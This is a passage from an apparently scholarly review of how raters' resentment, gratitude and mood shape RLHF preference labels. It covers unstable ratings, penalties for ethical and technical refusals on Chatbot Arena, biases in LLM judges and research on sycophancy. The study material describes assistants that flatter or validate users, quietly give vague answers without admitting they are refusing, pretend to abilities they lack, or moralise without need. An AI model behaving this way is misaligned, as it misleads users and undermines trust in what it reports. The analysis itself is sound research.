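- On borderline prompts, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support and away from a stock refusal.

This is a hypothesis without data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20%, the 15 points and the correlation of 0.1 as illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers. Those workers may also rank assistant responses, or work for the same contractors as people who do, but nobody knows how often.

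Only the prediction about exposure tests the raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern the behaviour of finished models, which a company could also produce by deliberately designing a warm assistant. The framework is mainly useful for knowing what to look for, such as preferences that drift within a session or jump when the share of upsetting prompts rises. If labels stayed stable after researchers controlled for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

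A strained mood contributes to the attitude effect only if it changes how raters react to the assistant, by making them quicker to resent a brusque answer or to feel grateful for a kind one. If it only makes them tired, they will make more mistakes of every kind.

### Unstable labels

Many ratings change when the same person rates the same thing again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in two public datasets whose scales run to 100. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator gave the same reply to a greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", ratings of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful various requests are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor and 0 to a rewording of it. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

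These inconsistencies don't seem to be just random slips, which would mostly average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. A developer's choice of whose labels to keep could therefore change what an assistant learns to treat as harmful.

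That figure warrants caution. For this analysis, the researchers counted annotators as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot among requests on the same theme, relative to their ratings in general. Someone who saw real differences between two requests about weapons could therefore count as inconsistent. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators, a size a developer might use. Verdicts flipped for 17 requests when the panels contained only the more consistent annotators, and for 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. Requests near the dividing line seem to flip rather easily whichever half of the annotators is kept.

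Instability in ratings is not a sign of blame. The PluriHarms annotators were rating requests, so they had no assistant's conduct to resent. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had rated an identical exchange very differently, and judged that 25 involved content about which people could hardly have a real preference, like the greeting. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have weighed different considerations each time. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first looked balanced and later looked evasive. Irritation at evasiveness may have played a part, but we cannot confirm this from the ratings.

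Blame can also affect labels consistently. An annotator who resents moral lectures will mark them down every time, and so will pass a consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about annotators who understand "helpful" in an unusual way but apply that understanding reliably. A developer who filters for consistency could end up keeping the annotators whose resentment most reliably affects their labels.

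### Tests that could isolate attitude

The cleanest test is a matched pair. A researcher writes two responses with the same information and decision, but adds an accusation to one. Under a standard that ignores manners, the quality gap is zero by design. If 60% of raters then prefer the version without the accusation, the attitude gap is about 0.41. A researcher needs about 2,200 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a shift from 50% to 53%.

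In practice, it is hard to change only one thing. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, the share of responses that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers tended to become shorter. They had to set the refusals aside before comparing tones. A compliment also adds length, and removing an accusation may remove the reason for a refusal.

An even stricter test shows all raters the same response but changes what they believe about it, as Dandekar and colleagues did with their driving videos. Researchers could tell one group that the assistant had no access to a file, and another that it had access but did not look. If the second group marks down the same sentence more often, the wording can't explain the difference. This test is particularly good at detecting blame because an excuse should soften resentment without making a sentence clearer or better written.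 The second group might also mark the sentence down because they think it is false, so researchers would have to rule that out, for instance by using a response that makes no claim about access.

Another approach is to compare human raters with an LLM judge. If people reject an accusing response more often than the judge does, resentment might explain the gap, unless the judge has learned the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a bias could pass from one model to another without a human rater.

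LLM judges also have weaknesses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but explicitly pressed them to change their minds, they typically did so in about 91% of cases. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the order of two responses had a far larger effect on LLM judges than the small imbalance they found among their own annotators. A gap between people's choices and an LLM judge's is therefore a reason to look more closely at certain pairs, but a poor estimate of how much people blame the assistant.

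Researchers could also show the same two responses to the person who made the request and to a stranger. If the person with the locked cabinet rejects an accusation more strongly than the stranger does, she may be reacting to the insult, but she may also know something the stranger doesn't, such as that she had already tried the manufacturer. Giving the stranger a full account of what she wanted would reduce that problem. Comparing two groups also reveals only the difference between them, as follows from the result of Ferrara and colleagues. If the stranger feels indignant on her behalf, as Strawson would expect, the comparison will miss the indignation that both groups share.

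Repeated ratings are best suited to detecting mood. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, after at least 20 other items and preferably in a different session. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. To study irritation, a researcher could ask annotators to judge the same pair before and after reading a run of rude or unhelpful responses. A control group would read ordinary responses instead, because people also change their minds when they are bored. If only the first group's judgments changed, that would suggest that irritation from one exchange affects how annotators judge the next.

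### What raters give as their reasons

It would be much easier to ask raters why they chose a response. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had to explain each choice in writing, and Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort 6,618 of the explanations by what they discussed. About 61% discussed correctness or completeness. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness, and 0.6% mentioned politeness. In 1.4%, annotators mentioned whether a response agreed with the user or matched the user's way of writing. Wang and colleagues took these results as a sign that their instructions had focused annotators on substance.

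That may be right, but there are other explanations. The instructions told annotators what should count, so an annotator who disliked a response's tone had good reason to write about its clarity instead. Wang and colleagues also analysed only one explanation per task, always from an annotator who agreed with the overall verdict, which would exclude a lone annotator who took offence. And their categories did not include blame, gratitude or feeling insulted. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), explanations are only one or two sentences long, and annotators with so little space will probably give the most respectable reason. About half of these explanations contain words associated with correctness.

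People are also bad at knowing why they chose something. Wu describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in the stockings that did not exist.

Wu found something similar in preference labelling. Fifty people compared AI responses and then justified their choices, but four times each, they were shown the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They didn't report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that correctly connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, for being specific and accurate.

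A few of these people may have noticed the swap and not bothered to object, since some of their explanations fitted the response they had originally chosen and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment also did not test whether feelings had influenced the original choices. But it does show that an explanation about accuracy is weak evidence that accuracy decided the choice. An explanation such as "it talked down to me" is better evidence of the rater's reason, because the instructions gave the rater no reason to make it up. Written explanations can therefore show that some raters resent an assistant, but they will probably understate how many.

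### When annoyance is a fair judgement

Even a developer who could measure a rater's annoyance perfectly would have to decide what to do about it. Suppose someone asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and the assistant gives correct instructions followed by an irrelevant paragraph about knife crime. Under the HelpSteer2 instructions, that paragraph should count against the response. The rater noticed the fault because it annoyed them, so removing all effect of the annoyance from the label would discard good evidence.

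The same annoyance leads to a mistake if the rater penalizes the response more than the fault deserves. If the rater rejects a correct but preachy response in favor of one that recommends the wrong angle for the blade, the label is wrong under instructions that put correctness above clarity. A rater who assumes that the preachy response must also have the angle wrong is making a different mistake, called a halo effect. And when someone asks about taking two sleeping pills together, a warning may be the most important part of the answer, even if it is unwelcome.

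Excuses are harder to classify. When an assistant fails to read a file, its response is no more useful if the reason was lack of access, so a rater who grades only usefulness should ignore the excuse. But labels also train the next version of the assistant. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge an action by what the trained system will be able to do. For example, a skilled driver may do best on a short road along a cliff edge, while a clumsy driver should learn to take the long way round. If an assistant cannot open files, raters who punish it for admitting this might teach it to pretend that it can. In that case a forgiving rater gives the more useful label, even though the rater is reacting to the assistant and not to the text.

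Overreactions can also be informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied machines that infer what people want from how they act, and found that systematic irrationality reveals extra information about people's goals if the machine models it correctly. A machine that wrongly assumes people are rational can do worse than one that learned nothing from them. By analogy, a developer who knew that raters roughly double the proper penalty for preaching could halve it and keep the useful part. But to find out that the factor is two, the developer would again have to separate quality from attitude.

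An experiment could test whether raters' annoyance tracks a real fault in the response. A researcher could add the same lecture to responses to requests that need it and requests that don't, and compare each response with a version without the lecture. If raters penalise the lecture only where it is needless, their annoyance reflects a real fault. If they penalise it equally in both cases, they are reacting to being lectured. Someone would still have to decide beforehand which requests need the lecture, because that can't be determined from the raters' labels.

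## How raters and users judge refusals

An assistant makes an ethical refusal when it judges a request wrong or unsafe, and a technical refusal when it lacks the ability or information to help. Both leave the person without an answer, but an ethical refusal may also imply that the person was wrong to ask, and only a technical refusal comes with an excuse that might soften resentment. If people rate ethical refusals lower than technical ones, one possible reason is that they resent being judged.

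The wording of refusals gives people something to resent. Zappavigna's *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (2025) found that when chatbots turn down unsafe requests, they tend to apologise and then moralise. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses from language models and found that most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which the researchers describe as shifting the blame onto the user.

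### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, looked at how refusals fared in 49,938 single-prompt Chatbot Arena comparisons. Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", labelled 3,500 responses from the matching comparisons by hand, and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier distinguishes between refusals, normal answers, and disclaimers, in which the model mentions an ethical concern or a technical limit but attempts the task anyway. It classified 88% of held-out responses correctly. In the full dataset it found 2,655 ethical refusals and 3,202 technical ones, together about 6% of responses.

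| Type of response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters disliked both kinds of refusal, but ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. When Pasch controlled for which models were competing and the length of their answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

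The two categories are not clearly distinct. Pasch's own example of an ethical refusal is a reply to someone who asks how to hack a computer: "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." It contains no moral reason, so a reader has to infer one from the request. Pasch also counted responses that gave both kinds of reason as ethical. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) tried to sort refusals into 16 categories and gave up on making them mutually exclusive. For instance, a text-only model that declines to draw a gory picture both cannot and should not draw it. Random misclassification would make the two categories' win rates look more alike, so the true gap may be somewhat larger than measured.

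Pasch does not say when people cast these votes. Chiang and colleagues began collecting votes in April 2023, and Pasch's study appeared in January 2025, so the refusals came from models that are now at least about two years old. Arena has also published votes from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). The 2025 release contains 135,634 votes on 53 models, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). Repeating Pasch's analysis on that release would show whether the penalty has changed. Technical refusals have probably changed, because an assistant that can search the web no longer needs to decline a question about today's gold price.

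Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a different method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They trained a small neural network to find the main ways paired responses differ, without deciding in advance what to look for, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each difference affected the choice, controlling for length. In the Arena votes, refusing had the strongest effect, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 points. But voters did not object to every admission of a limit. A response that claimed it could generate images did about three points worse than one that said it couldn't, a difference small enough to be noise.

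### Sensitive requests and longer refusals

If voters resent unjustified accusations, they should be more forgiving when a refusal is plainly justified. Pasch checked this with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. The 796 ethical refusals of flagged requests won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the other 1,859. Many of the unflagged requests were for things like light-hearted jokes or help cheating at video games.

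The difference is in the expected direction, but it could have another cause. Refusals of flagged requests also tied more often (45%, against 38% for unflagged requests), probably because the competing model was more likely to refuse as well. A refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against a full answer, so its win rate could rise even if voters were no more forgiving. Pasch's comparison does not control for this.

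The results for particular topics are even less certain. Refusals won 17% of the time on hateful requests (7 of 41) and 5% of the time on sexual ones (2 of 42). The 15% figure for illegal activity is more certain because it is based on 443 refusals.

Longer ethical refusals won more often, by about nine percentage points per standard deviation of length, which is a large difference for responses that win only 8% of the time. Ethical refusals whose content was closer to the user's request also won slightly more often, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Pasch concludes that models should avoid stock phrases and offer reasons or alternatives.

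That is sensible advice, but we can't tell whether voters were less offended by longer refusals or found them more useful. A long refusal may suggest a legal way to do the same thing, which is useful whether or not the reader is offended. If explanations helped only when the assistant had passed judgement, they might be soothing resentment. Extra length had no significant effect for technical refusals, but the estimate was 2.6 points with a standard error of 3, so it is not reliably different from the effect for refusals that pass judgement.

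### Comparing people with LLM judges

In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B as a comparison group. The models, which had no stake in the requests, judged the same pairs of answers that people had voted on. Pasch then estimated by how many percentage points each kind of refusal lowered a response's chance of winning, controlling for length, similarity to the request and the type of answer the other model gave.

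| Who judged | Penalty for ethical refusals | Penalty for technical refusals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23 | 29 | −6 |

Users penalised ethical refusals 12 points more than technical ones. This gap alone is poor evidence of blame, because the two kinds of refusal respond to different requests. If a user asks for today's gold price, the other model probably can't provide it either, but it may well supply a crude joke when asked for one. An ethical refusal is therefore more likely to be compared with an answer that fulfils the request.

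GPT-4o judged the same responses to the same requests, however, and penalized ethical refusals eight points less than technical ones, whereas users penalized them 12 points more. Subtracting GPT-4o's difference from the users' removes whatever affected both equally and leaves 12 − (−8), or 20 points. Using Llama 3 as the judge instead gives 18 points. This is the closest the Arena data come to isolating blame, so the estimate's robustness is worth testing.

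Ties are one possible problem. Users declared a tie in 41% of comparisons involving an ethical refusal, but GPT-4o did so in only 19%. Some of the users' ties may be cases where both models refused and the voter had no preference. Since a tie does not count as a win, frequent ties lower the win rates in users' votes. But Pasch also reports the effects on losses, so we can count each tie as half a win. The users' penalties then become 30 and 18 points, and GPT-4o's 9 and 19. The final figure rises slightly, to 22 points, so ties do not explain it.

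A more serious problem is that the judge, GPT-4o, is itself a language model trained to refuse some requests, so it may treat a refusal as a sign of good behaviour. Pasch favours this explanation and calls the pattern a moderation bias in the judges. If this bias fully explains the 20 points, they measure GPT-4o's leniency rather than resentment. If instead an impartial evaluator would penalise both kinds of refusal equally, users would account for 12 of the points and GPT-4o for eight. The data don't show what an impartial evaluator would do.

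Newer LLM judges disagree with people about refusals much less than GPT-4o did, which suggests that GPT-4o's leniency accounted for a large part of its 20-point gap with users on ethical refusals. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared human choices on 27,734 pairs with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request, instead of refusing it, helped a response about six points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. On requests that were only potentially sensitive, Claude differed from people by about four points and the other two judges hardly differed.

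The two studies are not fully comparable, because Wedgwood and colleagues added two other datasets to the Arena votes, and people in those datasets may mind refusals less. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. GPT-4o may have had a similar bias, and Pasch did not control for which model wrote each response when comparing the judges with people. But this bias is unlikely to explain much of the difference between them, because Llama 3 comes from a different company and gives almost the same figure as GPT-4o.

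Even a perfectly fair judge would differ from a user who asks for an erotic story, because only the user wants the story. Movva and colleagues found that Arena responses that avoided sexual or intimate roleplay lost 14 points. The user's disappointment at not getting the story reflects a loss of usefulness, but both disappointment and resentment would contribute to the 20 points.

Disclaimers allow a further check, which Pasch did not make. An ethical disclaimer also expresses moral reservations, but the user still gets help. If moral commentary itself made users angry, they should penalise ethical disclaimers more than technical ones, relative to GPT-4o. Users took off 6 points for ethical disclaimers and 9 for technical ones, while GPT-4o took off 5 and 6. Relative to GPT-4o, users therefore penalised ethical disclaimers about 2 points less than technical ones, a difference indistinguishable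 from zero. These data show no sign that users punish an assistant for voicing disapproval if it goes on to help. They either object to being denied something on moral grounds or mainly mind not getting it.

### Experiments with different refusals

Experiments can show people different responses to the same request, which solves the problem of comparing a gold price with a crude joke. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The researchers gave participants both a request and a motive for making it. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone looking for jokes to turn against a group of people. The chatbot saw only the request, which was the same in both cases, and gave one of five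 prepared responses:

- Direct refusal: it declined without giving a reason.
- Explained refusal: it declined and said why.
- Redirection: it declined but offered information on a safer, related topic.
- Partial compliance: it gave general and deliberately vague information, without saying that it was holding anything back.
- Full compliance: it gave a complete and specific answer.

Participants then rated the response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, appropriateness and how frustrating it was. They preferred full compliance, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. Of the other four response types, they rated partial compliance highest and direct refusals lowest. Partial compliance reduced positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusals did. Explained refusals and redirection fell in between, with explained refusals slightly ahead, especially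 on transparency.

The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. This counts against the idea that people resent refusals because they feel falsely accused, since the humorist should then mind a refusal more than the person planning to insult people. When Zheng and colleagues analyzed each type of refusal separately, they even reported that people in the malicious role reacted worse. That result is hard to interpret because their regression also included a term for whether the chatbot had responded appropriately to the motive. In this experiment, the motive and the response together fully determine that term, so the regression cannot separate its effect from the effects of the motive and the response.

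But the participants were only pretending to be humorists, so they had no real request or reputation at stake, and a refusal did not accuse them personally of anything. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check whether people stayed in role. Participants were in some ways closer to third-party raters, so the experiment is weaker evidence about users with requests of their own.

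The strongest predictor of the ratings was how well the response matched the participant's expectations. This may mean that people judge assistants by whether they respond as expected. But participants rated the match and the other qualities in the same questionnaire, so a halo effect could also explain the result.

The success of partial compliance also has two possible explanations. People may find some information more useful than none, or they may prefer not to hear "no". Testing the second would require comparing two equally vague responses, only one of which includes a statement that something was left out. If raters preferred the response without that statement, they would be rewarding the assistant for concealing a refusal. Training on those labels could produce an assistant that evades questions instead of openly declining to answer them.

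Reasons seem to matter even when they come with no extra help. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) studied how people react when a model refuses a request because of a technical limit or a policy. Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their response types from this work and cite it as evidence that people find refusals without a reason especially frustrating. They also found that explained refusals did better than direct ones. An explanation does not get the task done, so explained refusals probably do better because of how the person is treated, although a reason can also help someone rephrase the request.

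Frustration need not involve blame, however. Zheng and colleagues defined it as feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed.

### How reward models scored the same responses

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether reward models share people's preferences. They had five widely used reward models and GPT-4o score all five kinds of response. The requests included 45 of the researchers' own, which sound harmless, and 440 from another dataset, which sound harmful but can be harmless in the right context. The evaluators scored responses to each request with no stated motive, with a benign one and with a malicious one.

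Most of the six evaluators responded to the motive behind a request. For harmless-sounding requests, a malicious motive shifted the highest scores from full and partial compliance to direct and explained refusals. For harmful-sounding requests, the evaluators disagreed, and two of the reward models scored full compliance highest regardless of motive. Of the four ways of declining, participants had liked partial compliance best, but the evaluators often scored it lowest.

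People's dislike of flat refusals does not automatically show up in a reward model's scores. Not every disagreement between participants and a reward model is a fault in the model, since participants wanted full answers even for malicious purposes. The low scores for partial compliance are harder to explain. The reward models may be penalising vagueness, which is a real fault in most answers. If so, developers who train on these scores will push assistants towards open refusals, whereas we would expect the opposite if the scores mainly reflected users' annoyance.

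### Datasets in which refusals do not lose

Some evidence appears to show no refusal penalty at all. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, a large public dataset of human choices between responses from Anthropic's models. They found refusals in about 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected responses and concluded that refusing made little difference to which response people preferred.

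The figure of 72% is hard to believe. Oprea and Bâra do not explain how they detected refusals, and at most one of the six final responses they print as examples declines anything. Movva and colleagues, who studied the same dataset, found that only 9% of pairs differed in whether the responses refused a violent or illegal request, and 23% differed in whether they deflected or expressed uncertainty. Those figures exclude pairs in which both responses refused, but such pairs are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

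The two rates may also match so closely because the chosen and rejected texts overlap. HH-RLHF stores each response with the whole conversation before it, which is the same for both versions. Oprea and Bâra report an average length of more than 900 characters for both and an identical maximum of 10,991, which suggests that they measured entire conversations. If their refusal detector also ran on entire conversations, a refusal early in a conversation would count toward both rates, and the rates would be nearly equal whatever people preferred.

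Even a reliable detector could find refusals and deflections at similar rates in chosen and rejected responses, making raters seem nearly indifferent when they had two opposite preferences. According to Movva and colleagues, refusing a violent or illegal request raised a response's chance of winning by 14 points in HH-RLHF, while deflecting instead of answering directly lowered it by 14. If these effects produced 57–43 splits and no pair involved both, refusals and deflections together would make up about 15% of the chosen responses and 17% of the rejected ones.

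Different instructions could explain why refusals sometimes won in HH-RLHF but rarely on Arena. Anthropic asked its annotators to choose the more helpful and less harmful response, without defining either term in detail, as von Recum and colleagues point out. An annotator who has to think about harm has a reason to choose a refusal over a response that explains how to commit a crime. Arena voters get no instructions, and most presumably just want an answer to their question.

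Other comparisons between datasets fit this explanation. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that general Arena votes, unlike those in two other datasets, did not favour responses that were more polite, less harmful or more attentive to ethics. In one of those other datasets, PRISM, Movva and colleagues found that people marked down responses that declined to give an opinion on controversial topics (by 14 points) and responses that asserted definite opinions (by 8 points). So people outside Arena dislike some refusals too, but they don't simply reward the most direct answer.

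We cannot attribute the whole difference to the instructions, because the datasets also differ in their raters, their requests and the models that wrote the responses. A researcher could settle the question by giving the same pairs to two groups of raters, only one of which gets Anthropic's instructions. If the instructions are responsible, a developer could reduce the penalty for justified refusals without finding out how much of it is resentment.

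### How much of the penalty could be resentment

On Arena, responses lose 20 points for a technical refusal, which implies no judgement of anyone, and 32 for an ethical refusal. If both kinds deprive the user of about as much, lost usefulness explains roughly 20 of the 32 points, and resentment and everything else account for the other 12.

The 12 points could all come from something other than resentment. Users are more likely to vote against a refusal to tell a crude joke when the competing model tells one, and Movva and colleagues found that Arena users who voted against refusals often did so in favour of toxic content. Those voters may just have wanted the content. But the first 20 points may include some resentment, because people can also take "I can't" for laziness or evasion. Using GPT-4o's 12-point penalty as the measure of lost usefulness would leave 20 points unexplained, but this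 assumes that GPT-4o isn't biased towards refusals, and it probably is.

Resentment may therefore account for several points of the penalty, but the data are also consistent with it accounting for none. In favour of resentment, people prefer refusals that give a reason, and ethical refusals do worse than technical ones even with controls. Against it, voters did not single out ethical disclaimers, and people playing an innocent role minded refusals no more than people playing a malicious one. To measure resentment's share, researchers would need to compare matched refusals of the same request, one citing inability and the other disapproval, each against the same competing answer. Zheng and colleagues kept the request the same but did not compare those two reasons.

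Developers also need to know how many of these labels are wrong. About 70% of the ethical refusals on Arena were of requests that OpenAI's tool did not flag, and many of those refusals probably deserved to lose. Refusals of flagged requests lost about 340 comparisons, or 0.7% of the dataset. Under a standard that puts harmlessness first, some of those 340 labels are mistakes, whether the voter was offended or just wanted the answer. These mistakes are few, but they involve the requests for which it matters most that a reward model learns when refusing is right.

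## How raters judge flattery and agreement

Gratitude can presumably raise a response's rating if resentment can lower it. Researchers often report that assistants learn to please people from preference labels. The evidence covers several behaviours, and raters have different reasons to like each one.

### Agreement, validation and praise

Suppose a father tells an assistant that he read his daughter's private messages because most teenagers hide drug use from their parents, and asks how to raise the subject with her. The assistant could agree with his claim about teenagers, validate his conduct by telling him he was right to look, or praise him as a caring father. It could do one without another, for example by calling him a caring father but telling him he should have left the messages alone.

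*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model repeats a user's stated opinion or mistake. *ELEPHANT* adds tests for emotional validation, vague suggestions in place of clear guidance, acceptance of a doubtful premise, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on. Models that do one of these things don't reliably do the others, so a finding about one kind of sycophancy is weak evidence about another. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on the new tests but the most sycophantic on an earlier research group's tests.

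Raters are most plausibly acting out of gratitude or liking when they reward a response that praises them. A compliment does not help a father talk to his daughter, but as Strawson noted of good manners, the benefit can lie entirely in the attitude shown. Early experiments on flattery by computers suggest that people enjoy compliments even from a machine.

Validation can raise a rating through feeling, belief, or both. When the assistant tells the father he did the right thing, he may rate the response highly because he feels grateful, or because it has convinced him and he thinks it is correct. Agreement with a factual claim can raise the rating without any feeling. If he already believes that most teenagers hide drug use, a response that confirms it will look more accurate to him, just as a teacher with a faulty answer key gives marks for wrong answers.

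A preference for agreement could also come from blame, since people may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy agreement. Raters' dislike of contradiction can't be separated from their enjoyment of agreement using the labels alone, because a bonus of 0.3 for the agreeing response and a penalty of 0.3 for the disagreeing one produce the same score gap, and so the same choices.

### Matching the user's beliefs

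The claim that preference data reward agreement goes back mainly to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features. The features included how truthful, empathetic and assertive a response was, and whether it matched the user's views. They then predicted the human choices from these comparisons:

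P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is the weight raters seem to give that feature when the other features are equal. The Bayesian analysis started by assuming that each weight was probably small and as likely to be negative as positive, then revised this assumption using the data.

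The 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset, which predicted about 72%. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

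This is good evidence that raters in this dataset favoured responses that fitted the user's views, but that category is much broader than flattery and includes preferences as well as beliefs. If someone who says they hate coriander asks for a curry recipe, a recipe without coriander matches their preference, and raters should prefer it. A response can also match a user's belief by confirming something true. Sharma and colleagues did hold truthfulness constant, but only as GPT-4 judged it, and truthfulness has little bearing on whether a recipe suits the user's tastes. On the other hand, the starting assumption that the weights are small pulls the estimates towards zero, so the real effects may be somewhat larger than six points.

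A second test came closer to harmful sycophancy. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. For each one, they prepared a response that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and another that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing response persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair without internet access.

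The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. As Sharma and colleagues emphasise, the crowdworkers were judging arguments about someone else's belief, so the test can't show that people like to hear their own views confirmed. They had to decide which of two arguments was sound without being able to look anything up, and some well-written falsehoods fooled them.

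Developers can help raters who can't tell that an answer is false by giving them more time, expertise or a search engine. But a rater who is grateful for the false answer might choose it even with this help.

### Advice about one's own behaviour

The strongest evidence that people prefer validation comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's verdict was the opposite. Each participant read one reply that either defended or criticised the person's behaviour. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real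 conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had been instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their behaviour.

Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated increase in each rating when the reply was approving.

| Experiment | People | Quality of the response | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
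| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the approving AI more. They became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which people considered agreeable models less biased and afterwards thought they were more intelligent and empathetic themselves.

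Each participant saw only one side of the comparison, so these ratings are more like a thumbs-up than a choice between two responses. The effect is moderate. The confidence interval for the live chat implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in the quality ratings. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one whose AI approved of them would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

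It is less clear that gratitude caused this. Cheng and colleagues measured trust in the AI's abilities and trust in its morals. The questions about morals covered whether the AI is considerate and has goodwill, so they come closest to what Strawson thought gratitude responds to. If participants were responding mainly to apparent kindness, we might expect moral trust to rise more than trust in the AI's abilities. In the live chat, the two rose by almost the same amount, 0.45 and 0.43 points. Participants seem to have thought better of the AI overall, which could be a halo effect.

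Participants may also have believed the AI's approval. Someone who leaves a conversation convinced they were right has reason to think the AI gave good advice. Participants often called the approving AI objective, fair or honest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint that such remarks were about as common in the other group, so people did not seem to notice when the AI told them what they wanted to hear.

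In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half were neutral, but people rated their quality about the same, with no significant difference. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that it is "really about what the AI tells you about your actions", according to Fortune (2026). An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of a third of a point, and a friendly tone is not the same as a compliment. Still, the result suggests that people were reacting more to the verdict on their behaviour than to the tone.

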